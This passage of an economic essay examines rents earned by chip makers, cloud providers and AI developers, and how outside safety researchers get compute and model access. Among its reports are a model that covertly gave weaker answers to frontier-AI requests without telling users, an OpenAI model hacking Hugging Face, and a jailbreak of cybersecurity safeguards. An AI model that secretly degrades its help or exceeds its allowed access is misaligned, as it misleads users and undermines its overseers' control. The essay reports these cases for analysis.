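Nvidia dominates the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) cites a market share of 86 percent. The table gives the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what it sold. The figures come from NVIDIA (2025), a 2026 NVIDIA earnings release, and two press reports on the latest quarter: Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* and NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

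| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (company forecast) | about $130 billion | 71–72% |

Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent means it charges four times what its products cost to make. Research, salaries and other operating expenses use up little of the difference. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had 66 percent of its revenue left after production costs and operating expenses.

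NVIDIA reported operating income of $137.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, excluding some costs such as employees' stock. That is nearly twelve times its operating expenses in the previous year, calculated the same way. The comparison is rough, because NVIDIA's chips build on many earlier years of work and other companies lost money trying to do the same, but a normal return on past research is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

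The profit could come from a single seller's markup, a shortage, or both. If it came only from a markup, the formula for the most profitable price would imply that a 1 percent price increase would lose Nvidia just 1.3 percent of its sales. Customers could also buy as many chips as they wanted at Nvidia's price. But in November 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and a year later his interim successor, Colette Kress, described "demand far exceeding supply". Executives have an incentive to tell investors this, but Nvidia also doubled its revenue in that year without lowering its margin.

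A queue for chips suggests that Nvidia charges less than some buyers would pay. A cloud provider that gets chips at Nvidia's price can collect part of the rent.

How long such rents last depends on new supply. According to Pirrone and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC controls 70 percent of the world's most advanced chip production, and a new factory takes five years and more than $20 billion to build. Large buyers have alternatives to Nvidia. Anthropic, for example, also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD. But these chips relieve the shortage less if they are made in the same factories as Nvidia's.

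### Memory makers

Nvidia's margin is falling mainly because memory has become more expensive. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'; Sees Margins Falling To 71%*, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" in August 2026 and expected memory prices to rise further the following year. Nvidia buys memory from three major suppliers, so it cannot easily avoid these increases.

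Suppose Nvidia sells a system for $100,000 that costs $25,000 to make, and more expensive memory adds $3,500 to the cost. At the old price, the margin drops from 75 to 71.5 percent. If Nvidia raises the price by the same $3,500, its profit on each system returns to $75,000, but the margin recovers only to about 72.5 percent. Nvidia forecasts a margin between 72 and 73 percent in its next fiscal year, which is consistent with keeping its profit per system while customers pay for the memory. The forecast depends on customers accepting price increases that Nvidia has already made.

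Kress called the memory shortage "a symptom of the same demand surge" that benefits Nvidia. This fits Ricardo's account, in which demand for the final product raises the price of the scarce input. Unless memory has become more expensive to make, the price increase is rent for as long as the shortage lasts.

New factories would end the memory shortage. Nvidia is working with its suppliers to expand capacity, and its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory contracts. These contracts make new factories less risky to build, but they also reserve memory for Nvidia, which may leave less for smaller chip designers.

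### Cloud providers

Model developers pay cloud providers large sums. In 2025, almost half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft. These figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter on AI companies' finances, therefore treats them as reported, not officially filed.

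Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the computing power, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog post on the company's stock-market prospectus. Anthropic also agreed to pay two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips.

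These sums are revenue, not profit, and much of the revenue pays for chips. In the earlier example, a chip-hour cost its owner $2, of which $1.50 paid for the chip. If the chip came from Nvidia, about $1 of that $1.50 goes to Nvidia's operating profit. A cloud provider that charges $2 therefore collects no rent, but about half of what the laboratory pays goes to Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they can keep this share or charge customers less.

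Even with full information about rental prices, it would be hard to tell whether a provider collects rent. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, use a standard formula for the yearly cost of owning equipment, which in a competitive market equals its rental price. Leaving out electricity and staff, it amounts to:

Yearly cost = P × (i + δ + f)

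Here P is the chip's price, i is the return investors require, δ is the share of its value the chip loses to wear, and f is the rate at which the price of an equally good new chip falls. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, with i at 10 percent, δ at 20 percent and f at 15 percent. Owning it costs $18,000 a year, or $2.25 an hour if customers pay for 8,000 hours. If a shortage stops new chips from getting cheaper, f is zero and the cost falls to $1.50 an hour. A provider that still charges $2.25 then collects 75 cents an hour in rent.

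Long contracts make posted prices even less informative, because large customers pay the prices they agreed to earlier. A small safety laboratory without such a contract pays the current price.

New providers are entering the market, which limits any markup. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71 percent from a year earlier, to $60.1 billion. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses almost tripled, to $47.5 billion. A cloud provider's advantage may therefore come less from renting out chips than from having obtained the chips and the electricity to run them. Pirrone and colleagues consider energy the emerging constraint, because power demand from American data centers is growing faster than the available supply. Owners of sites with a large power connection could then collect rents even if chips became plentiful.

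### Model developers

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate developers' margins from leaks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, made its costs much clearer.

| Share of revenue | Nvidia, quarter to July 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Left after direct costs | 75% | 85% |
| Left after all operating costs | 66% | −4% |

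According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in these six months and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, which left 85 percent of the revenue. After marketing costs, in which Anthropic includes fees to companies that resell its models, 66 percent was left. A year earlier, the two figures were 12 and 2 percent.

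More efficient models and the shortage of chips each explain part of this rise. Anthropic says customers want more than its compute can supply, so it has little reason to lower prices to attract more of them. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, up from 40 cents in early 2025. It links this increase to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If chips became more valuable after Anthropic signed its contracts, Anthropic keeps the difference instead of the chips' owners until it has to renew those contracts.

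The 85 percent margin is therefore a poor guide to how cheaply Anthropic could offer access. Suppose a safety team buys $100,000 worth of model use. Serving the team costs Anthropic about $15,000 on average. But if all its chips are busy, selling to the team at cost means turning away a customer who would have paid $100,000.

Anthropic earns a large margin on sales but not a steady profit, because research takes most of its compute. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025.

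These losses do not rule out rent, because a fast-growing developer uses current revenue to fund its future models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Its entire compute bill for 2025, including compute for customers, was $7.3 billion. If the models it sold in early 2026 came mainly from research in 2025, that research has already earned well over its cost, even with a generous allowance for salaries. On this view, the company loses money only because it spends so much more on its next models.

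But competition may force Anthropic to spend that much on research. If it would lose its customers within a few months of cutting research, then the research is a cost of staying in the market, and the apparent rent is spent on keeping up with competitors by developing the next model. Anthropic's accounts fit both interpretations.

### Why prices can fall while rents persist

The price of a fixed level of AI capability is falling fast, but this may be weak evidence against the claim that owners collect large rents. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and the price per token can move differently from the cost of a task or research project.

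Suppose a task takes a million tokens and the developer charges $10 per million. A new model that needs only 600,000 tokens does the task for $6 at the same price per token. A year later, a small model may do it for $1. But suppose a safety team wants to study failures that appear only when the newest model works for days. If each run takes 20 million tokens at $10 per million, 500 runs cost $100,000. Studying the newest model has not become cheaper, even though the team's AI assistants have become much cheaper. Better models may make these studies more expensive, because they can work on longer tasks.

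A developer can also cut prices and keep its margin. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If the $10 task cost Anthropic $1.50 to serve and both numbers fall by 40 percent, the customer pays $6, serving costs 90 cents, and the margin is still 85 percent. $1.50 of compute now completes one and two thirds tasks, so if customers want the extra work, Anthropic still collects $10 for it and earns as much from each chip as before.

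Competition reduces rents more directly. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, according to Epoch AI, so a developer can charge a large premium only for what its newest models do better. Customers also respond to quality. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls Anthropic's 45 percent revenue growth in the third quarter disappointing by the company's own standards, and attributes it partly to weaker models and stronger rivals.

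Developers may even be helping rivals catch up by selling them access to their models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who violated its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that these customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers.

This competition puts more pressure on the price of models than on the price of chips. A laboratory that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one stops paying the developer, but it still has to rent chips to run the new model.

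### Is compute a moat?

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether the leading developers have a moat in compute, meaning an advantage that outsiders cannot easily overcome. Those who doubt it point out that at least five companies have plenty of compute, and that if any one of them sells access, outside researchers can use a model near the frontier. They also argue that selling makes commercial sense, because building models and finding uses for them take different skills. Some writers doubt that compute limits safety research at all.

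Those who believe in the moat expect developers to change their behavior once AI systems can automate research. Developers might then gain more from using chips for their own research than from serving customers, and outside projects would fall behind. They might also stop selling their best models for fear of misuse, or because they could earn more by using the models themselves. Buying from a competitor three months behind would then be of limited help to outside projects, since three months could make a huge difference to what a model can do.

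Anthropic's accounts give some support to both sides. Nearly 12,000 organizations each spend at least $100,000 a year on access to its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Yet Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. More efficient models also reduce the share needed for customers, so the drop doesn't prove the predicted shift.

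The two sides are partly talking about different inputs. Many customers can use the same model without using it up, so one willing seller can give every outsider access to it. But computing time on a chip that goes to one customer is unavailable to the others. Suppose five developers have 100,000 chips each, and four of them keep all their chips. If the fifth sells access, nobody has to go without a frontier model, but all the customers together share at most 100,000 chips. They don't need the other developers' consent, but chips are still scarce. Since the seller can fill its chips with customers at a high price, it has little reason to charge a low one.

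One willing seller is therefore enough for a team that mainly needs to query a frontier model or use a good AI assistant. A single seller helps much less if the team has to train large models, or if safety research has to keep pace with capability research at companies with far more chips.

A surplus of chips would weaken the moat. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If demand falls short, Anthropic will still have to pay for much of the capacity, so it could gain by selling what it doesn't use at almost any price above the cost of running it.

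### Rent, return or both?

Chip design shows the clearest rent of the four layers, because Nvidia keeps two thirds of its revenue after paying for production and current research. Memory makers appear to be collecting a temporary rent that new factories could end. The evidence of rent is weakest for cloud providers, because their prices must cover expensive chips that may lose value quickly. Model developers earn a great deal on each sale, but the large ones whose accounts are known have so far spent most or all of it on further research and growth.

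Dividing the money between layers is harder than this ranking suggests, because the companies own parts of each other. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. At the price of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. Nvidia, TSMC, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the same time.

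Such stakes reduce what a supplier gains from a high price. If a cloud provider owns a tenth of a developer and charges it an extra dollar, the provider's stake loses about ten cents in value, so the provider gains only about 90 cents. The provider may therefore accept a lower price for chips and take part of its profit through the shares. Official statistics do not solve the problem of measuring rents either, because national accounts count some cloud services as ordinary purchases rather than as the use of capital, which inflates the software industry's measured profits (Bontadini and colleagues).

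Shared ownership gives suppliers some reason to limit the markups they charge each other, but not the markups they charge an independent safety laboratory in which they own no shares.

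## Why would priced access leave too little safety research?

When a safety laboratory pays more for a chip-hour than it costs to supply, the difference is a transfer from the laboratory's funders to the chip's owner. Suppose a philanthropist funds a project that needs 1,000 chip-hours, and the price rises from $2, the cost of supply, to $5. If the philanthropist covers the increase, the owner receives an extra $3,000 and the laboratory produces the same results.

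But if the philanthropist has only $2,000, the laboratory can buy just 400 chip-hours, and the project shrinks. Someone else can use the other 600, so society loses only if that use is worth less than the research would have been, or if the chips sit idle. Rents alone therefore don't explain why there would be too little safety research. There must also be a reason why an input would go to a less valuable use, or to none.

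### Why the chip-hour goes to someone else

A safety laboratory can't charge most of the people who benefit from its results. Suppose one more chip-hour of safety research is worth $100 to society, but the laboratory can offer only $10 for the chip-hour. A commercial user offers $30, which is also what its work is worth to society. The chips' owner sells to the commercial user, and society gains $30 instead of $100.

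If the chip-hour costs $2 to supply, the owner collects $28 in rent, but the rent doesn't cause the loss. The commercial user would still outbid the laboratory if a government taxed away most of the $28, or if thousands of small owners competed for customers. A price cap of $10 wouldn't reliably help either, since both users would want the chip-hour at that price and the owner would have to choose between them on some basis other than price.

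Perfect price discrimination, in which a seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay, normally eliminates the loss from a single seller's markup. The seller no longer has to turn away anyone who would pay more than the cost of supply. It makes no difference here, because the laboratory would still pay at most $10, which is less than the $30 cost. A funder could help by giving the laboratory another $21, so that it can offer $31. Society would then gain $70, which is the $100 benefit minus the $30 cost. The $31 payment is only a transfer.

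This doesn't mean that all chips should go to safety research, because each additional experiment is likely to be worth less than the one before. Suppose the laboratory can always offer a tenth of what its research is worth, and the commercial price stays at $30:

| Chip-hours for safety | Value to society per hour | Laboratory's highest offer per hour | More valuable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | $100 | $10 | Safety |
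| Second 1,000 | $80 | $8 | Safety |
| Third 1,000 | $60 | $6 | Safety |
| Fourth 1,000 | $40 | $4 | Safety |
| Fifth 1,000 | $20 | $2 | Commercial |

Society would do best with 4,000 chip-hours of safety research, but the laboratory buys none, and the loss comes to $160,000.

Near-free labor makes this kind of loss larger. In the earlier example with a fixed amount of compute, unlimited labor quadrupled the research that one extra chip-hour adds. Suppose that before labor became cheap, the chip-hour was worth $25 in safety research, the laboratory could pay $2.50, and the commercial user offered $7.50. The commercial user still got the chip-hour, but society lost only $17.50, the difference between $25 and $7.50. If cheap labor quadruples all three numbers, the loss rises to $70.

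The loss also depends on what the commercial user does with the chip. It is smaller than $70 if the user's work benefits people who don't pay for it, and larger if the work speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

### Pricing chips and pricing weights

The $30 price of a chip-hour equals what society gives up when the chip does safety research instead of commercial work. Suppose a funder multiplies every dollar the laboratory offers by ten, so that the laboratory's offers match the value of its research to society. The laboratory then buys 4,000 chip-hours. The price stops it from buying a fifth thousand, which would be worth more in commercial use. For a rival good, the remedy is therefore to give safety researchers more money. A lower price could lead them to use too many chips.

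Frontier weights differ from chip-hours because one team's use takes nothing away from anyone else. Suppose a study of a closed model's internals is worth $200,000 to society, and the team can pay $20,000 for access. Providing access costs the developer $5,000 in staff time and security, but the developer charges $50,000. The team gives up, and society loses a net benefit of $195,000. No one else gains from this team's lack of access, whereas commercial users got some benefit from the chip-hour that the laboratory couldn't afford.

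Price discrimination works in this case. If the developer knows what the team can pay, it can charge $20,000 and earn $15,000 more than its costs. A funder could also make the study possible by paying the $30,000 the team can't, but most of that money would be rent.

Charging for access can waste much of the potential value of research. In the earlier example, a single owner charges $500,000 for access that costs nothing to provide. The less valuable half of the projects don't go ahead, so society loses a quarter of the total value. With two owners who set their prices independently, it loses 44 percent. If the projects' values reflect only what researchers can pay, and society gains ten times as much, the loss in dollars is also ten times as large.

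Developers can reply that they need revenue above their running costs to pay for training. That is a good argument against free access for everyone, but a weaker one against a low price for safety researchers alone, who probably bring in little revenue. Limiting the low price to them may be difficult, because some of the customers who already violate Anthropic's terms might claim to be doing safety research.

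A researcher who sends prompts to a closed model uses both its weights and the chips that run it. If chips are idle, any price above the cost of serving the researcher may exclude useful research for no benefit. If all the chips are busy, a higher price partly reflects what another customer would have paid to use them.

### Refusing access at any price

A developer may refuse access even to a team that can pay. Suppose it believes that sharing the weights of its best model adds a 0.1 percent chance of a theft that would cost it $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, far more than most safety teams could offer. Whether the refusal harms society depends on what harm the developer is trying to avoid.

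If a developer fears that giving researchers access would let a rival learn its trade secrets, much of its expected loss would be the rival's gain, so the expected loss to society is smaller than the loss to the developer. Developers still need some protection from copying, or they would have less reason to invest in new methods. But a developer that cares only about its own profits will refuse some access even when the benefit to society would outweigh the risk.

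The developer's interests conflict more sharply with the public's when a finding would be embarrassing. A study showing that a model deceives its users might cost the developer $50 million in sales, but only because customers learned something useful and stopped buying. The developer may therefore have the strongest desire to prevent findings that matter most to the public.

Fear of misuse is a better reason for a developer to refuse access, because people outside the company would bear much of the harm. A developer that ignored this harm would give access too freely. The risk also varies between kinds of research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes interpretability results as relatively unproblematic to publish, but warns that some work on robustness could teach attackers how to get around a model's defenses.

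### Do accidents and customers give owners enough reason to pay?

Owners have their own reasons to support safety research. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that users will resist AI agents that don't do what they intend, so developers who neglect alignment will fall behind. He adds that companies face large liabilities if their models cause harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*. Meta delayed its Muse model by several months to strengthen safety and security.

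The argument about liability is strongest when harm is immediate, easy to trace, and small enough for the developer to pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose a project reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 million to society. If the developer would pay for only $5 billion of the damage, because victims couldn't prove what caused the rest, the project is worth $5 million to the developer.

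Accidents can still prompt a large response. In July 2026, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But that extra compute goes to monitoring rather than research. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left the company and criticized it for fixing problems only when they emerge (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). A company that waits for problems to emerge will do too little research on failures that are catastrophic the first time they happen.

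Zuckerberg's other argument, about customers, treats safety as a complement to the product. If a safer model sells better, its developer has a reason to fund safety research or give outside researchers cheap access. This depends on what customers can observe. A business will quickly notice an agent that ignores its instructions, but not a model that would deceive its developers in some rare situation. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes a similar point about training data that improves safety. Spending more time collecting this data may make a developer less competitive, depending on how much consumers care about safety, and developers also have an incentive to leave the work to others.

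Even when customers do pay for safety, the developer may not receive enough of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells an AI model to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it in customer chatbots. The companies bear the cost of the chatbots' mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model. They can also improve the model's safety with data of their own. In the simplest case, with a fixed subscription fee, the provider chooses the amount of safety data *n* that maximizes:

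φ × m × λ × n^ρ − λₚ × n

Here *m* is the number of companies, λ is each company's cost per data point, and λₚ is the provider's cost per data point. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data fits the companies' needs. The bargaining power φ determines what share of the companies' savings the provider receives.

Suppose there are 20 companies, a data point costs each of them $10 and the provider $1, and both ρ and φ are 0.5. The provider collects 2,500 data points, which spare each company from collecting 50 of its own. If it collected 10,000, it would spend another $7,500 and spare each company another 50, saving the companies $10,000 in total. But the provider would receive only half of those savings, or $5,000, so it stops at 2,500.

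In this example, the companies collect the missing data themselves, so their chatbots are just as safe but the industry spends $2,500 more than necessary. If the companies rely entirely on the provider's data, too little investment by the provider can also make the chatbots less safe. But competition generally makes the companies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model applies to errors such as bad legal advice from a chatbot.

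Owners' incentives therefore favor research that improves a product soon and in ways customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research in particular is probably in short supply, because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others.

### Could the people who benefit pay the owner?

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargaining can solve such problems. If ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, the resource ends up in its most valuable use, whoever owns it at the start. In the chip-hour example, the people who would gain $100 from safety research could together pay the owner $31 and still be $69 better off.

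Whether the beneficiaries can agree to pay for a project depends largely on how many of them there are. Suppose a project needs a million chip-hours, so the beneficiaries gain $100 million and have to pay $31 million. If ten companies gain $10 million each, they can agree to pay $3.1 million each and cancel the deal if any of them refuses, so no company can benefit without paying. If 100 million people gain $1 each, each would owe 31 cents. Collecting the money could cost more than that, and each person would do better by letting the others pay. Many of the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe may not have been born yet, and they can't bargain.

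Liability law can reduce the number of people who have to agree to fund safety research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that if developers are liable for the harm their models cause, only they need to coordinate, rather than the many potential victims. But developers will want enough research only if liability covers most of the harm.

Bargaining can fail even among a few companies. In Tsoy's model, the downstream companies would sometimes gain by agreeing to jointly pay the provider for more safety before it invests. But each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has invested, so they don't make that joint payment.

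A researcher and a developer can reach a deal more easily because there are only two of them, but their deal can ignore the public's interests. If publishing a study would cost the developer $50 million in sales, the developer might give the researcher cheap access in return for the right to block publication. Both could be satisfied, but customers would never hear about the problem the study found.

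### Could developers do the research themselves?

A developer that studies its own models doesn't need anyone's permission, pays no markup, and doesn't have to show its secrets to outsiders, so in-house research solves most of the problems with access to weights. Chips remain a problem because the developer still gives up $30 for every chip-hour it uses for safety research instead of selling. If the research is worth $18 to the developer, $10 through fewer accidents and $8 through a better product, the developer will sell the chip-hour.

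The values of the company's staff and leaders can change this decision. If they care enough about safety to give up another $15, the research is worth $33 to the company and it goes ahead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that such values may lead companies to do more safety research than commercial incentives alone would, because the founders of three leading AI companies wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

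Cheap AI labor could weaken researchers' influence over what companies fund. A company that needs skilled researchers has a reason to fund the work they care about, because otherwise they may leave. If AI systems can replace them, the company has much less reason to worry about losing them.

A developer can also keep its results to itself. Suppose a new safety method would be worth $20 to each of five developers. If the one that discovers it keeps it secret, society gets $20 of the possible $100, even though the method would work just as well if all five used it. In-house research is therefore enough only if the developer values safety highly enough to give up revenue and shares results that help its rivals.

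### How much compute do developers use for safety?

Few figures are available, and they measure different things. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's figures, which come from a week in July 2026. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's promise, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated in August 2024. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a staffing estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched public profiles and websites.

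| Company | Safety's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 6% | Compute for AI research and development |
| Anthropic | 12% | Compute for research done by AI itself |
| OpenAI | at least 20% (promise) | All computing resources |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | about 3% (373 of more than 11,000 people) | Staff |

Anthropic's figures are the only measurements of compute in the table. The company calls them conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Anthropic's prospectus and estimates based on it suggest that training, research and internal use took about $6 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. If 6 percent of that went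 to safety, safety work used roughly $350 million of compute in those six months. But the 6 percent comes from a single week, which may not be typical, and the research compute it covers may not exactly match what the $6 billion covers.

Outsiders cannot check such a number themselves. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let independent evaluators monitor these measurements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what every chip is used for and publish totals. They also suggest where to draw the line between capability research and other work, since a company could otherwise improve its figures by relabeling projects.

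OpenAI's promise covers "safety efforts", which may include much more than research. If the new monitoring adds 20 percent to OpenAI's total compute use, it will make up a sixth of the new total. Counting that as a safety effort would fulfill most of the promise, even if OpenAI ran no experiments.

The staff estimate is weaker still. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint that it was too low but gave no other numbers. A LessWrong post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, looks at published research instead of staff and finds that safety's share has fallen at Anthropic, though it acknowledges that Anthropic may be publishing more about its products.

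Infobae notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models, so a low share of compute doesn't prove that there is too little safety research. Whether the share is too low depends on what the next chip-hour would achieve. Six percent may be enough if Anthropic's safety teams already have all the chips they can use well, but even 20 percent could be too little if they have to postpone valuable experiments while less valuable capability work goes ahead. A list of the safety projects that a company turned down for lack of chips would therefore be better evidence than the average share of compute it gives to safety.

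Safety gets a higher share of compute in research done by AI, but this may only be because people still direct the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work. If AI systems take over those runs as well, safety's share of their compute could fall back toward 6 percent. The higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that automation favors safety, though experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that agents can already do some safety research with little compute.

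## How do AI developers decide which outside safety researchers get access?

Most outside safety researchers use frontier models on the same terms as any other customer. A few organizations get more access, such as a model before its release, a version without safeguards, or desks inside the company. Developers decide which organizations get this access and often what those organizations may publish. Several disputes in 2026 made the developers' reasons public, and the price of access was seldom the main problem.

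### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It had held back earlier models of this class because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities, but it now considered its safeguards strong enough. When a request triggered the safeguards for cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model answered and the user saw a notice of the switch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes another safeguard, which Anthropic explained in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card (a document about a model's tests and safeguards). If a request seemed to involve frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable deliberately gave weaker help without telling the user.

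Anthropic estimated that Fable would weaken its answers in about 0.03 percent of traffic. That could still be a large share of AI researchers' requests. If AI researchers send one request in a thousand, and all the affected requests are theirs, Fable would weaken 30 percent of the answers they get. They would also have reason to distrust the rest. A safety team whose new training method failed could not tell whether the idea was bad or Fable had given a weakened answer.

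Critics protested within hours, including some safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the hidden loss of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else.

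The next day, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and promised to make the safeguard visible, so researchers would know when it was limiting Fable's help. Anthropic did not promise to remove the safeguard, so they still wouldn't get Fable's full help. It also warned that the safeguard might wrongly treat more harmless requests as prohibited.

In its system card, Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company said it was worried about faster AI development, while critics suspected it didn't want its models to help competitors. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the limit slows down both reckless developers and careful rivals.

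### Contract terms against competing models

The terms the system card refers to forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic had already enforced them against OpenAI in 2025. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's programming tools before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that such use was normal in the industry and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

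Anthropic made an exception that let OpenAI, a direct competitor, continue to use Claude for evaluations and safety work. A developer can therefore separate safety work from competitive use when it knows the customer and can talk to it. This is harder with thousands of unknown customers, because a project to make a model safer may use the same training code as a project to make it more capable. Anthropic's consumer terms also list training any AI model as an example of prohibited competition. Read literally, they could prohibit a safety researcher from using Claude to help train a small model with a hidden flaw.

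Strictly enforcing its terms would cost Anthropic the revenue it gets from customers who violate them. Giving up that revenue would make commercial sense if rivals among those customers would otherwise take even more business from Anthropic later.

### When governments decide

Three days after Fable's release, a US export control directive overrode Anthropic's choices about access. The Center for AI Safety reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. To comply, Anthropic suspended access for every customer. The order reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order, arguing that probably no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

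Nationality also mattered in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organization outside the United States had access to the model when it was released. AISI couldn't simply sign up as a customer after the release either, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners.

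Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, so it may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy does not always delay AISI's access until a model is released.

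### The case for equal access

*Model access for third-parties*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that equal access should be one of the AI safety community's top priorities for the next 6 to 12 months. It defines a model access gap as the difference between what a frontier developer's employees can use and what outsiders can use. The outsiders it has in mind include safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and grantmakers, but not the general public or competing developers. The post lists five causes of a gap, from the most to the least serious:

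| Cause | How it holds outsiders back | What the post expects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | Developers never offer their best models to the public | More likely than not for AI researchers with superhuman skills |
| Delay | Insiders can use a model months earlier | Public models will be 3 to 6 months behind |
| Safeguards | Models refuse requests from outsiders but not from insiders | Probably a minor problem if developers verify who their users are |
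| Cost and rate limits | Outsiders can't afford or obtain as much use as insiders | Funders can pay if developers charge no markup |
| Tuning | Outsiders can't train the model for their own tasks | Probably a minor problem |

A fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. The post illustrates this with numbers from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies when AI might automate research. They show how many times faster software research would go with AI's help, depending on which model the researchers can use:

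| Date | Best internal model | Model three months behind | Model six months behind |
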